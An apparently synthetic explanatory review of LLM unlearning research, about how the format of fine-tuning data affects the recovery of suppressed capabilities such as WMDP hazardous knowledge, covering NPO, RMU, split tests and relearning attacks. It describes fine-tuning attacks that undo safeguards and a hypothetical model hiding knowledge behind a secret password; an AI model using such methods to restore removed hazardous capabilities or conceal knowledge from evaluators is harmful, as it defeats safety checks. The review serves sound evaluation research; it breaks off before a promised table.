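# How the format of fine-tuning data affects the recovery of suppressed model capabilities

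## Suppressed capabilities and the data used to recover them

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is in a text. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers sometimes want to remove something a trained model has learned, such as a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining from scratch without that data is prohibitively expensive, so they usually train the existing model a little further until it stops producing the unwanted information. Researchers then test how well this suppression holds by training the model again and checking what it recovers. The result depends partly on the text they use for this last step, including whether it takes the form of articles, questions with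 answers, multiple-choice items or reworded sentences.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been through its main training, or pretraining. The training program gives the model a text and compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually come next. The loss measures the mismatch as the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each correct token. The program then computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The format of the data affects which tokens count toward the loss. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, trained on questions with answers and computed the loss over the answer tokens only. An article has no question to leave out, so normally every token in it counts, including those unrelated to the fact of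 interest.

This procedure does not delete facts, because a model has no separate entry to delete for each one. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as spread over many weights, which also serve other knowledge. Fine-tuning can therefore block an answer somewhere on its way to the output and leave most of what produced it in place. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial network with an output unit that stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. After training had silenced the unit, a usable signal remained below the threshold, and restoring a single number from an earlier copy of the network partly exposed it. The paper does not establish that language models work the same way, but evidence from language models points in that direction. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) recovered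 forgotten facts without changing the weights, by adding a fixed shift to the model's internal activations while it ran. The researchers derived the shift from other people's data so that it would not carry the forgotten facts itself.

A suppressed capability is knowledge or behaviour that a model no longer shows but may still hold in its weights. The alternative is removal, which *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines exactly. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948, but suppose another model were trained in a world where it dated from 1949, and both models were then made to forget the year. If the forgetting worked, nobody could tell from the final weights which world each model came from. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is zero, where Y is the answer, θ is the weights after training and U is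 the forgetting procedure. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, and nobody can compute the mutual information for a real model, so the field relies on tests.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) draws the line differently. It calls a capability concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and erased if none can. By this definition, NPO and RMU, two of the methods described below, erase knowledge, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can recover some of it. By Deeb and Roger's standard, any knowledge that fine-tuning recovers without reteaching it was never removed. Knowledge described as "erased" in one paper may therefore count as merely hidden under another paper's definition.

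### Methods of suppression

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. It uses two datasets: the forget set, which covers the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It runs fine-tuning in reverse on the forget set, moving the weights so that the loss goes up and the correct answers become less probable. It has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that the push on the weights stays about as strong after the model has already lost an answer, so that the model drifts steadily away from its starting point and ends up producing gibberish. Gradient difference adds a counterweight, ordinary training on the retain set:

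Loss = −Loss(forget set) + α · Loss(retain set)

The number α sets how much the retain set counts, and α = 0 gives gradient ascent again.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the proposal of Zhang and colleagues, keeps the direction of gradient ascent but lets the push fade. It borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and keeps only the worse half of each pair: the answer to be forgotten. Write r for the probability that the model now gives this answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is the average over the forget set of

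(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive setting. Differentiating this gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and the factor is 1, so the two methods begin with the same step. Once the answer has become a hundred times less probable, the factor (for β = 1) is about 0.02, and training hardly touches that answer any more. As β approaches zero the fading disappears and NPO turns into gradient ascent. The method has a weakness that bears directly on wording. Probabilities must add up to one, so whatever the forgotten answer loses goes elsewhere, and Shankar and colleagues report that much of it can go to close paraphrases. A model may then stop giving the exact sentence and still give the same fact in other words.

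Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), as described by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, ignores the model's output and trains the activations of one layer, the numbers that layer passes on for each token. On forget-set text, training penalises the squared distance ‖activation − c·u‖², which pushes the activations towards a fixed random vector u scaled up by a constant c. On retain-set text, it penalises any distance from the original model's activations. Later layers then receive noise when the forbidden subject comes up and roughly the usual signal otherwise. RMU changes weights in only three layers, and Li and colleagues remark that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers meant to read the right answers off the activations, and these did barely better than chance. This is weaker evidence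 of removal than it looks, because Deeb and Roger point out that people have extracted the knowledge from RMU models with hand-written prompts. The weights must therefore still have held knowledge that the probes failed to detect.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe refusal training as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. In practice, developers combine several techniques. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) lists the main ones as training on example instructions, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and direct optimisation on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These techniques teach the model to respond to certain cues and are not designed to remove the knowledge behind the answers. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), repeated training on toxic prompts makes the model also refuse other toxic prompts,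 because they are similar, and harmless prompts that only sound toxic. Models seem to keep recognising harm even after their refusals weaken. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that harmfulness can still be read from inside models after harmless fine-tuning has made them refuse less.

### WMDP and TOFU

Two benchmarks appear in most of this work. One is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy of Li and colleagues, which consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. As a proxy for hazardous knowledge, the questions test knowledge that is close to it or leads up to it, and experts removed whatever they judged sensitive. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues tested a model on 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. The model's accuracy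 on these was close to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU.

Unlearning with RMU lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The biosecurity forget set consisted of research papers, so the model was trained on prose during unlearning but tested with multiple-choice questions.

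TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning of Maini and colleagues, avoids hazardous material. It uses GPT-4-written profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each, 4,000 in all. Models have not seen these authors in pretraining, so researchers first fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. This way, they know exactly where the knowledge came from and can train a comparison model that never saw the forgotten authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning. Models learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, however, whereas they learn the knowledge tested by WMDP in pretraining. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on facts learned in fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

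TOFU's scoring is also designed to limit the effect of wording. A model fine-tuned on one phrasing of an answer gives that phrasing an inflated probability, so Maini and colleagues compare a paraphrase of the right answer with similarly worded wrong answers. Their sample question asks for the genre of an author named Carmen Montenegro. The training answer says she writes "predominantly" in historical fiction, the paraphrase calls historical fiction her "primary literary genre", and the wrong version replaces historical fiction with romance in the paraphrase. A model that has lost the training sentence but still favours the paraphrase over the wrong versions has kept the fact.

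### Content and format

Recovery fine-tuning is further training of a model to see whether a suppressed capability returns. Many papers call it relearning. The training text, called recovery data, has two properties that are easy to confuse.

One is content, meaning what the data is about. It may contain the very facts the model was meant to lose. It may contain other facts from the forget set, or general material on the same subject. Or it may be unrelated benign data, harmless text on some other subject entirely. The other property is format, the form in which the data puts whatever it contains. Here is one invented fact in five formats:

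| Format | The fact in that format |
|---|---|
| Raw text | Tarn Hill had poor harvests for most of a decade, and growers were losing their old varieties. The botanist Maren Oduvale founded a seed library there in 1962, in a disused chapel, and within a few years farmers from three valleys were using it. |
| Question and answer | When did Maren Oduvale found the Tarn Hill seed library? In 1962. |
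| Multiple choice | When did Maren Oduvale found the Tarn Hill seed library? A. 1951. B. 1958. C. 1962. D. 1970. Correct: C. |
| Fixed sentence template | Maren Oduvale founded the Tarn Hill seed library in 1962. |
| Paraphrase | Tarn Hill has had a seed library since 1962, thanks to Maren Oduvale. |

The rows of the table present the same fact in different formats. It is just as easy to keep the format and change the fact. "Ilse Varrow founded the Combe End seed library in 1987" uses the fourth row's template for a different fact, and "Piet Anselm founded the Graywater chess club in 1949" uses it for a fact about a different subject. Raw text, even in this short sample, also adds other facts and many more words, so switching from questions to articles seldom changes only the format.

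*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) separates content from format in an experiment on TOFU. The models were made to forget ten authors, then tested on whether fine-tuning on recovery data brought back the authors' full names. One set of recovery data shared only the test's content, with other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another shared only its format, with questions in the usual wording about the full names of authors the model had never been told to forget. Much other work lets content and format vary together. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark that the paper re-examines, sorts recovery data by closeness of topic. For a model made to forget Harry Potter trivia, the closest tier describes Harry Potter, the middle tier covers wizards and magic in general, and the furthest is "Lorem ipsum" filler. The filler differs from the closest tier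 in topic, in language and in not being real prose, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference affects recovery.

### The split test

If the recovery data contains the facts being tested, a good score is weak evidence that the model had retained them, since it may have relearned them from that data. Counting the training steps needed to recover the facts does not solve this problem. Deeb and Roger object that there is no baseline for how many steps would indicate hidden rather than lost knowledge. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) supports this objection. In that work, a network learned an artificial grammar, was fine-tuned on data that omitted some of the rules, and was then trained on the full grammar again. The rules took longer to return after longer fine-tuning. Relearning the lowest level of rules even took longer than learning it from random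 weights, because training first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning can therefore result from strong suppression, so it does not show that the knowledge was removed.

Deeb and Roger's own test avoids this problem by splitting the facts. It uses facts that the original model has learned and that can't be guessed from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess the year Pac-Man came out. The experimenter randomly divides the facts into two sets, T and V, suppresses both, fine-tunes the suppressed model on T alone, and measures its accuracy on V. The recovery data never mentions the held-out facts in V, so if the model recovers them, they must have remained in the weights. The idea behind the test is that unlearning often leaves the model with a general tendency not to produce facts of a certain kind, and that training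 on T removes this tendency for V as well. In most of their experiments, T holds 628 facts and V holds 157.

They summarise the outcome as a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the suppressed model after fine-tuning on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning)

Suppose V has 200 four-choice questions. The suppressed model answers 56 of them correctly, or 28%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on T, it answers 136 correctly, or 68%. The original model, after the same fine-tuning, answers 160 correctly, or 80%. The recovery rate is therefore 0.68 ÷ 0.80 = 0.85. Fine-tuning the original model too makes the comparison fair, because training on T can change a model's score on V for reasons unrelated to suppression, such as familiarity with the question layout.

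A model that guessed at random would score 25%, which gives a recovery rate of 0.25 ÷ 0.80, or 0.31. A rate of about 0.3 in this example would therefore mean that none of the suppressed capability had been recovered. Subtracting 25 points from both scores before dividing would change the rate from 0.85 to 0.78.

A high recovery rate is good evidence of hidden knowledge if T doesn't help with V, which an experimenter can check using a control model that never learned the facts. A low rate is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might leave V hidden even though the network still contained all the facts. The rate could also be low because the experimenter chose recovery data in the wrong format.

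### Three places where format enters

The split test, like any such test, requires a choice of format for three things: the data that suppresses the capability, the data meant to recover it, and the questions used for scoring. Deeb and Roger suppressed with plain text, then fine-tuned and scored with multiple choice, reasoning that unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of phrasing it. Their "plain text" consisted of short statements that GPT-4o wrote from each multiple-choice item, such as "In 1975, Juan Carlos I assumed the role of King of Spain". These statements are very different from an article, and closer to the last two rows of the table above than to the first. Yoon and colleagues used question-answer pairs both to suppress and to recover, and scored by having the model write an answer and checking whether it contained the author's full name.

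Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, deliberately varied the format of the fine-tuning data. They took one model suppressed by NPO on multiple-choice questions and another suppressed by RMU on running text, and fine-tuned each in both formats. They also found that the scoring format alone can decide a result. In a related test, they put an optimised string of tokens before each question and left the model's weights unchanged. The suppressed model nearly regained its old accuracy when they took the most probable of the four answer letters as its answer, but it improved little when they scored the text it wrote.

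Feng and colleagues observe that many studies of recovery fine-tuning assume the training and evaluation data share a format. Many also try only one format of recovery data. Even with just three formats (raw text, question-answer pairs and multiple choice), there are 27 ways to fill the three places where a format is chosen, and a study that fixes all three covers one of them.

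## Three views of what a one-format test shows

In an invented example, the choice of recovery data affects how much accuracy a model regains. The model answers 64% of a set of four-choice questions correctly before unlearning and 30% after. One team fine-tunes the suppressed model on multiple-choice questions about some of the facts in the forget set, and its accuracy on the held-out facts rises to 38%. Another team fine-tunes the same suppressed model on the same training facts, presented as raw text, and its accuracy on the held-out facts rises to 45%.

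Unlearning cost the model 34 percentage points. The teams can express their results as a share of that loss:

Share recovered = (accuracy after recovery fine-tuning − suppressed accuracy) ÷ (original accuracy − suppressed accuracy)

This gives a recovery of 8 ÷ 34, or 24%, for multiple choice and 15 ÷ 34, or 44%, for raw text. If the developer had promised that no more than a third would come back, a team testing with multiple choice would report that the method met the standard, while a team testing with raw text would report that it didn't.

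The two formats look much closer together on Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, which is 0.59 for multiple choice and 0.70 for raw text if the original model still scores 64% after the same fine-tuning. The share of lost accuracy recovered is also misleading when models have different accuracies after suppression. A model suppressed only to 40% that then reached 45% would have recovered 21% of its loss, yet it would answer as many questions correctly as the model that recovered 44%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes the same point about gains in accuracy generally, so it compares final accuracy on held-out facts, using saved copies of the models that had almost the same accuracy after unlearning.

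A seven-point gap could also be due to chance. Deeb and Roger scored 157 questions in each of two runs and put the margin of error at up to 5.5 points for a single accuracy, which implies a margin of nearly 8 points for the difference between two accuracies. Suppose that both teams used enough questions to show that the gap is real, but only the multiple-choice team published. Researchers have stated or implied three views on how a reader should interpret that team's 24%.

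### One format overstates robustness

The first answer is that 24% makes the unlearning look better than it was. A developer who says that a capability is gone is promising that nobody can bring it back, so what counts is the most effective attempt. Deeb and Roger build this into their definition of the best unlearning technique, U*:

U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[ Accuracy_V( Attack_T( U_{T∪V}(θ) ) ) ]

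In the formula, T and V are the two sets of the split test. The developer applies a technique U to the weights θ to suppress both sets, and an attacker who knows only T can use the resulting weights in any way to try to recover V. E averages the accuracy over random splits of the facts. The attacker chooses the attack that maximizes this average, and the developer looks for the technique that keeps that maximum low.

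Fine-tuning on multiple choice is one attack and fine-tuning on raw text is another. A one-format evaluation measures just one of the values over which the formula takes the maximum, so it gives a lower bound. The multiple-choice team knows that an attacker can recover at least 24%. The raw-text result raises the bound to 44%, another format might raise it again, and no format can lower it. (Noise complicates this slightly. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, which set the size of each training step, checked accuracy after each of six passes over the data, and kept the best result. The best of 36 noisy scores will tend to be a little too high.)

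Deeb and Roger write that their test sets a higher bar than earlier ones but doesn't guarantee removal, and they don't claim to have found the maximum recovery. For recovery data, they compared plain text with multiple-choice items, computing the loss on the answer letter, on the letter and answer, or on the whole item. Training on whole multiple-choice items recovered the most, so they used that.

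Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue by the same reasoning that the worst behaviour found by a prompt-only test is a lower bound on the worst the model can do. They borrow a principle from safety engineering, where buildings have to withstand several times the expected load. They tested eight unlearning methods against eleven attacks. One method, TAR, resisted eight of nine fine-tuning runs, but the other run raised the model's score on WMDP's biology questions by more than ten points. An evaluator who did only one of these runs would probably have missed the weakness. TAR had also damaged the model's fluency so badly that its robustness was of little use. All nine runs used running text, so the result is evidence for trying several attacks, but not specifically several formats.

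The choice of data can matter just as much. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used RMU to make a small Llama model forget 20 of TOFU's authors, then fine-tuned it on three sets of question-answer pairs. Their recovery score, where higher means more recovery, was 0.034 after unlearning. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.058 with pairs about the other authors, 0.075 with the forgotten pairs, and 0.810 with both together. A control model that had never seen the forgotten authors reached only 0.075 on the combined data, so the data had taught very little.

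Chen and colleagues explain part of this with the gradient. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight connecting input j to output i contains the factor x_j, the signal arriving at input j. If that input is active only for forgotten content, x_j is about zero on all other text, so training on other text barely changes the weight and leaves the effect of unlearning in place. This accounts for the weak result with the other authors, but not for the one with the forgotten pairs alone, which may be due more to the small size of that set. The experiment varied content and kept the format fixed. The same argument would apply to format if articles and multiple-choice items activate different inputs, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

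One-format testing is a bigger problem when researchers use the test to choose between defences. Suppose someone tries twenty versions of an unlearning method and keeps the one that recovers least after multiple-choice fine-tuning. This is as likely to favour a version that resists only multiple-choice fine-tuning as one that resists fine-tuning in general, so the winner's score is a poor guide to how well it will resist fine-tuning on articles. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) saw a similar problem with refusal training in *TamperBench*, where defences they had tuned against a weakened attack still failed against the full-strength one. They also cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred.

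The proposed remedy is to test each model with a variety of attacks. Hossain and colleagues run nine attacks on each model, try about 40 combinations of settings for each attack, and report the worst result. They discard any run in which the model loses more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test, because an unlimited search can produce models that comply with everything but are too incompetent to be useful. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, had already varied the dataset, learning rate and other settings across 26 attacks on biosecurity knowledge.

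*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to saying that a test with one format overstates robustness, though none of these papers does so explicitly. Qian and colleagues found that fine-tuning on raw text recovered more from models unlearned with RMU than fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions did. They noticed the gap only after building a defence that resisted the usual multiple-choice test, and concluded that unlearning should withstand "a diverse range of relearning attacks".

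### The tests are inconclusive in both directions

Feng and colleagues argue that current tests "may both overstate and understate unlearning success". They were responding to a series of papers that had called unlearning shallow because models recovered the knowledge so easily. In their analysis, that conclusion assumes that the recovery data does not itself help the model answer questions about the forget set, and that the evaluator knows which format the developer used for unlearning. The test understates success if the data does help, and can overstate it if the evaluator guesses the format wrong. They ran experiments in which each assumption failed.

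In the invented example, this could erase the advantage of raw text. Suppose the raw-text team also fine-tunes a control model, whose accuracy rises from 25% to 33%. Teaching could then account for up to 8 of the team's 15 points, leaving 7. If the multiple-choice data taught a control model nothing, the other team keeps all 8 of its points, and raw text no longer looks better. The subtraction is rough, because a suppressed model and a control model may learn at different speeds, but the 44% was not a safe estimate of what the model had retained.

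Real control models do learn from recovery data with enough training. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the control's recovery score rose from 0.060 to only 0.068 after one pass over data that included the forgotten pairs, but to 0.365 after ten. The score of the model suppressed with RMU rose from 0.035 to 0.461 after one pass and 0.999 after ten. Most of the RMU model's early rise was therefore real recovery, but recovery is harder to separate from new learning after more passes. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods and metrics, also compares unlearned models with a model trained without the forget set, and reports that many of them relearn the knowledge faster than that model learns it.

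Recovery scores are hard to interpret when unlearning has damaged the whole model, whether the scores rise or stay low. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a Zephyr-7B model that gradient ascent had left with a general accuracy of 26.3%. Recovery fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the forget set by 16.5 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 54.5%. Because the fine-tuning had partly repaired the whole model, the rise on the forget set is little evidence about that subject in particular. Three similarly damaged Llama models stayed damaged and recovered at most 1.2 points. Their low scores aren't evidence of successful removal either, because these models could answer few questions on any subject.

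Feng and colleagues' other complaint is that the scoring format can also decide the result of fine-tuning. Whether that undermines a test depends on what the test is for. It doesn't under Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, because a model that picks the right letters for held-out facts more often than a control model does still has some information about the answers in its weights, even if it can't write them out. Someone worried about misuse may care more about what the model can write. Feng and colleagues have this concern in mind when they ask evaluators to consider how people will actually use the model.

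They propose three changes. Evaluators should state how much information their test may have added to the model, and keep that amount within a fixed limit. They should report results for several answer formats side by side. They should also add tests for memorised text, because a model that still has a passage memorised after unlearning has not lost it. These changes would address much of the criticism, and Deeb and Roger's split test already limits how much the test teaches the model. When Deeb and Roger ran it on randomly generated birthdays, a model that had never learned any of them scored at most 31.2%.

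### Format is secondary

There is a serious case that the format of recovery data hardly matters, but it rests on scattered results and remarks, and no paper argues it outright.

On one view, an evaluator reaches the same verdict with multiple choice as with articles. If unlearning only stopped the model from using the knowledge, almost any further training will disturb whatever is blocking it. If the knowledge is gone, no format can bring it back, and the score will rise only if the data teaches the facts. Deeb and Roger's split test rests on similar reasoning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, the post that announced their paper, describes fine-tuning as a way to make the model "try" to answer, and many formats might each be enough for that.

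Qian and colleagues hypothesise that this could work so widely because ordinary unlearning adds one shared inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten material. Removing the inhibitor for some of the material would then remove it for the rest. They demonstrated the effect in a simple classifier that sorts points on a plane. After the classifier had unlearned two groups of points, retraining it on one group restored 93% of its original performance on the other.

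Several results from language models fit this picture:

- Although Deeb and Roger used different formats to suppress and to recover, they got back at least 88% of the original accuracy for facts learned in pretraining, with every unlearning method they tried that left the model's other knowledge largely intact.
- Che and colleagues took a single training step on a batch of 64 biology texts. With six of eight unlearning methods, this raised the WMDP biology score by more than 25 points.
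- According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on forgotten or related material from one WMDP subject, biology or cybersecurity, also recovers knowledge of the other.
- Yoon and colleagues found that "Lorem ipsum" filler restored Harry Potter trivia about as well as text about Harry Potter, once both had the same number of training steps.

Deeb and Roger also expected other fine-tuning tests for hidden knowledge to give results "highly correlated" with their own. They preferred their test because it allows more training without leaking the answers. A commenter on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that developers can patch individual jailbreaks (prompts that get around a safeguard) much more easily than individual fine-tuning attacks, and that attackers gain a lot from even a little effort. If so, a defence is unlikely to pass one fine-tuning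 test merely because it was tailored to that test.

Che and colleagues provide the best statistical support. They recorded how much each of their eleven attacks raised the biology scores of 65 models, then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in a large table. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation, and they write that this suggests the attacks "exploit models via related mechanisms". If pruning weights and searching for prompts have so much in common with fine-tuning, changing only the format of the fine-tuning data should matter less than changing the type of attack.

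That last step is weaker than it looks. The eleven attacks differed mainly in technique, and all the fine-tuning attacks used running text, as the unlearning had. The same analysis also separated two of the fine-tuning attacks from all the others. More importantly, a correlation between two formats doesn't show whether they recover the same amount. If raw text always recovered 1.8 times as much as multiple choice, the two would correlate perfectly, and a multiple-choice test would rank every unlearning method correctly while understating the recovery from each one.

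Even the ranking of suppression methods can depend on the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues suppressed knowledge of the same 20 authors with both NPO and RMU. After fine-tuning on the forgotten pairs alone, the RMU model appeared more resistant, with a recovery score of 0.075 against 0.204 for NPO. When they added the pairs about other authors, the order reversed, with scores of 0.810 for RMU and 0.396 for NPO. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning on the forgotten subject is a harsher test than fine-tuning on other subjects.

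The argument allows for knowledge that almost any data can restore and knowledge that is gone, but these cases show that some suppressed knowledge returns only with certain data. Yoon and colleagues also found that after 50 steps of gradient ascent, no amount of fine-tuning on other questions about the forgotten authors restored their names, while questions in the original wording about different authors did so within a few steps. The claim that format is secondary is most convincing for suppression methods that are easy to reverse. A one-format test matters more for methods that are harder to reverse, because they might pass it.

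### Why passing and failing are not equally informative

If unlearning removed some facts, then no recovery data, in any format, would bring them back without teaching them. Recovering the facts with one format therefore disproves the claim that they were removed, but failing to recover them doesn't prove it, because other formats remain untried.

In the invented example, suppose a control model stays at 25% after each team's fine-tuning. The multiple-choice result of 38% then shows that the suppressed model had kept some of the knowledge, and the raw-text result changes only the estimate of how much. If multiple-choice fine-tuning had left accuracy at 30%, that team could have concluded only that its data and settings recovered nothing, even though the raw-text team might still have reached 45%.

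Overstatement therefore threatens only favourable verdicts. Deeb and Roger found that unlearning had mostly hidden the facts models learned in pretraining, and tests with more formats could only strengthen that finding. Their results for the random birthdays are less certain. The models had learned these in fine-tuning, and after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is superficial and easier to undo. They may well be right, but results with another kind of recovery data could still prove them wrong. Such results could also overturn a paper's claim that a new defence is robust.

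An unfavourable verdict could be wrong if fine-tuning taught the model the capability rather than recovering it, which is why the control model matters. For memorisation tests, Feng and colleagues similarly treat a positive result as strong evidence that the information is present and a negative result as inconclusive.

A failed recovery attempt can still provide some evidence if the evaluator shows that the same attempt works elsewhere. Chen and colleagues excluded one optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, because it recovered nothing from any of their suppressed models and so gave no information about robustness. Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained hidden knowledge. They trained a set of birthdays into the first half of its layers, then froze that half and suppressed the birthdays using only the second. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35%, and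 their test brought it back to 83%. Once a test has recovered knowledge known to be hidden, its failure on another model is stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone, though Deeb and Roger caution that more natural cases may behave differently.

The discussion under the post about their paper raises a more troubling possibility. If a method ever resisted all fine-tuning, a model could appear to have forgotten something but still produce it when given a secret password, and the test would no longer reveal this. Passing the test is therefore good evidence of removal only as long as fine-tuning can easily recover hidden knowledge.

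Whether one method is more robust than another depends on how much capability fine-tuning recovers from each. The wrong recovery data can therefore reverse the comparison even when both methods fail, as happened with RMU and NPO.

### What the evidence has to decide

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions that experiments can answer:

- Does raw text recover more than questions and answers, and if so, from most suppressed models or only from those that resist the usual test? A large and general advantage would mean that many published robustness figures are too favourable.
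- Does recovery depend on sharing a topic with the forgotten material or on sharing its wording? If wording matters more, an evaluator who varies only the topic may miss the most effective data.
- Can harmless text on an unrelated subject restore a suppressed capability? The more reliably it does, the stronger the case that format is secondary.
- How much of the improvement is recovery, and how much is teaching? Feng and colleagues' doubts about unfavourable verdicts depend largely on the answer.
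- Do the same patterns hold for refusal training?
- When two formats give different results, is the format responsible, or did one model simply get more training steps, more tokens or a better learning rate?

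## Does raw text recover more than questions and answers?

Raw text sometimes recovers more than questions and answers, depending on how the developer suppressed the model and which facts the evaluator tests. Three studies fine-tuned suppressed models on both prose and multiple-choice questions, with different results. Deeb and Roger recovered the most with multiple-choice questions. Qian and colleagues recovered more with raw text, though mainly from models suppressed with RMU. Feng and colleagues found that recovery tends to need fewer samples when the fine-tuning data matches the format used for suppression.

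The studies also used different kinds of prose. Deeb and Roger used one- or two-sentence restatements of the questions, while Feng and colleagues used WMDP's document collections. Qian and colleagues say only that each group of questions had a "corresponding corpus". Because their protocol follows Deeb and Roger's, this corpus may consist of similar short restatements. If so, Qian and colleagues' result may not hold for articles.

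### Where multiple choice recovered more

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They used RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers to suppress three sets of pretraining knowledge: the years of twentieth-century events, subjects from MMLU, and a 785-question version of WMDP without near-duplicates. The recovery rate was at least 88% even though suppression and recovery used different formats. Stronger suppression did little to prevent recovery. On the event dates, they strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still recovered most of the dates.

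A mismatch between formats therefore does little to prevent recovery from these models, though another format might have recovered more. Deeb and Roger compared formats to choose their recovery data. Across several suppression methods and datasets, training on whole multiple-choice items, with the loss computed on both the question and the answer, recovered more than training on plain text or on items with the loss computed only on the answer.

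They published no figures for this comparison, so nobody can tell whether the lead was larger than the margin of error. The plain text also had a different layout from the text they used for suppression, so they didn't test the case where matching formats should help most, with recovery data in exactly the same form as the suppression data.

The best-performing variant is only partly practice for the test. Its loss includes the question, so the model has to predict the question's words one after another, as it would in prose. If only practice at choosing letters mattered, computing the loss on the letter alone should have worked about as well.

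In a separate test on WMDP, Deeb and Roger varied the format of the suppression data. The GPT-4o restatements gave the best balance across methods. RMU did better than gradient difference when the suppression text was on the right subject but did not necessarily contain the tested facts. Gradient difference did best when suppression, recovery and scoring all used multiple choice and the suppression loss covered only the answer tokens. Deeb and Roger suggest that RMU generalises more from its training text.

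This would make sense, since RMU acts on activations, while gradient difference acts on the probabilities of particular tokens. But gradient difference doesn't seem to depend on singling out the crucial token. When Deeb and Roger suppressed event dates by computing the loss on the year alone, they got about the same result as when they used the whole sentence.

### Suppression in layers

Qian and colleagues made the comparison while testing a new defence, Layered Unlearning, which is meant to create several inhibitors that cover different facts. They suspect that ordinary unlearning creates a single shared inhibitor.

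The developer divides the forget set into groups, called folds. With three folds, training proceeds in three stages:

1. Suppress fold A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Suppress A and B while training it to keep C.
3. Suppress A, B and C.

Every stage also includes ordinary retain data. In the first stage, the model has to keep answering questions from B and C, so it needs a mechanism that affects only A, not the whole subject. The second stage should add a mechanism covering A and B, and the third a mechanism covering all three.

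Suppose an attacker then fine-tunes the model on fold B. This should remove the two inhibitors that cover B, including the one that also covers C, so C returns. The inhibitor that covers only A stays in place, so A remains hidden. An attacker who has fold A can remove all three inhibitors and recover everything. The protection should therefore work mostly in one direction, keeping earlier folds hidden from an attacker who has only later ones.

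Qian and colleagues first saw this in the simple classifier described earlier. After layered unlearning, retraining on group B restored accuracy on group A to only 30%, instead of 93%, although retraining on A still restored B to 96%. In a tiny language model with three tokens, layering protected both groups, and swapping in the layered model's attention components transferred much of the protection. In full-sized models, the existence of the separate inhibitors is still a hypothesis, inferred from which facts return.

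### Where raw text recovered more

The full-sized experiments used the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr and three sets of 735 questions, from WMDP, MMLU and the event-date dataset. Qian and colleagues randomly split the questions into folds, fine-tuned each suppressed model on some folds and tested it on multiple-choice questions from the others. They compared RMU with SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO, each with and without layering.

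The table gives the percent accuracies on WMDP after fine-tuning on a single fold. The first number in each cell is for multiple choice and the second is for raw text.

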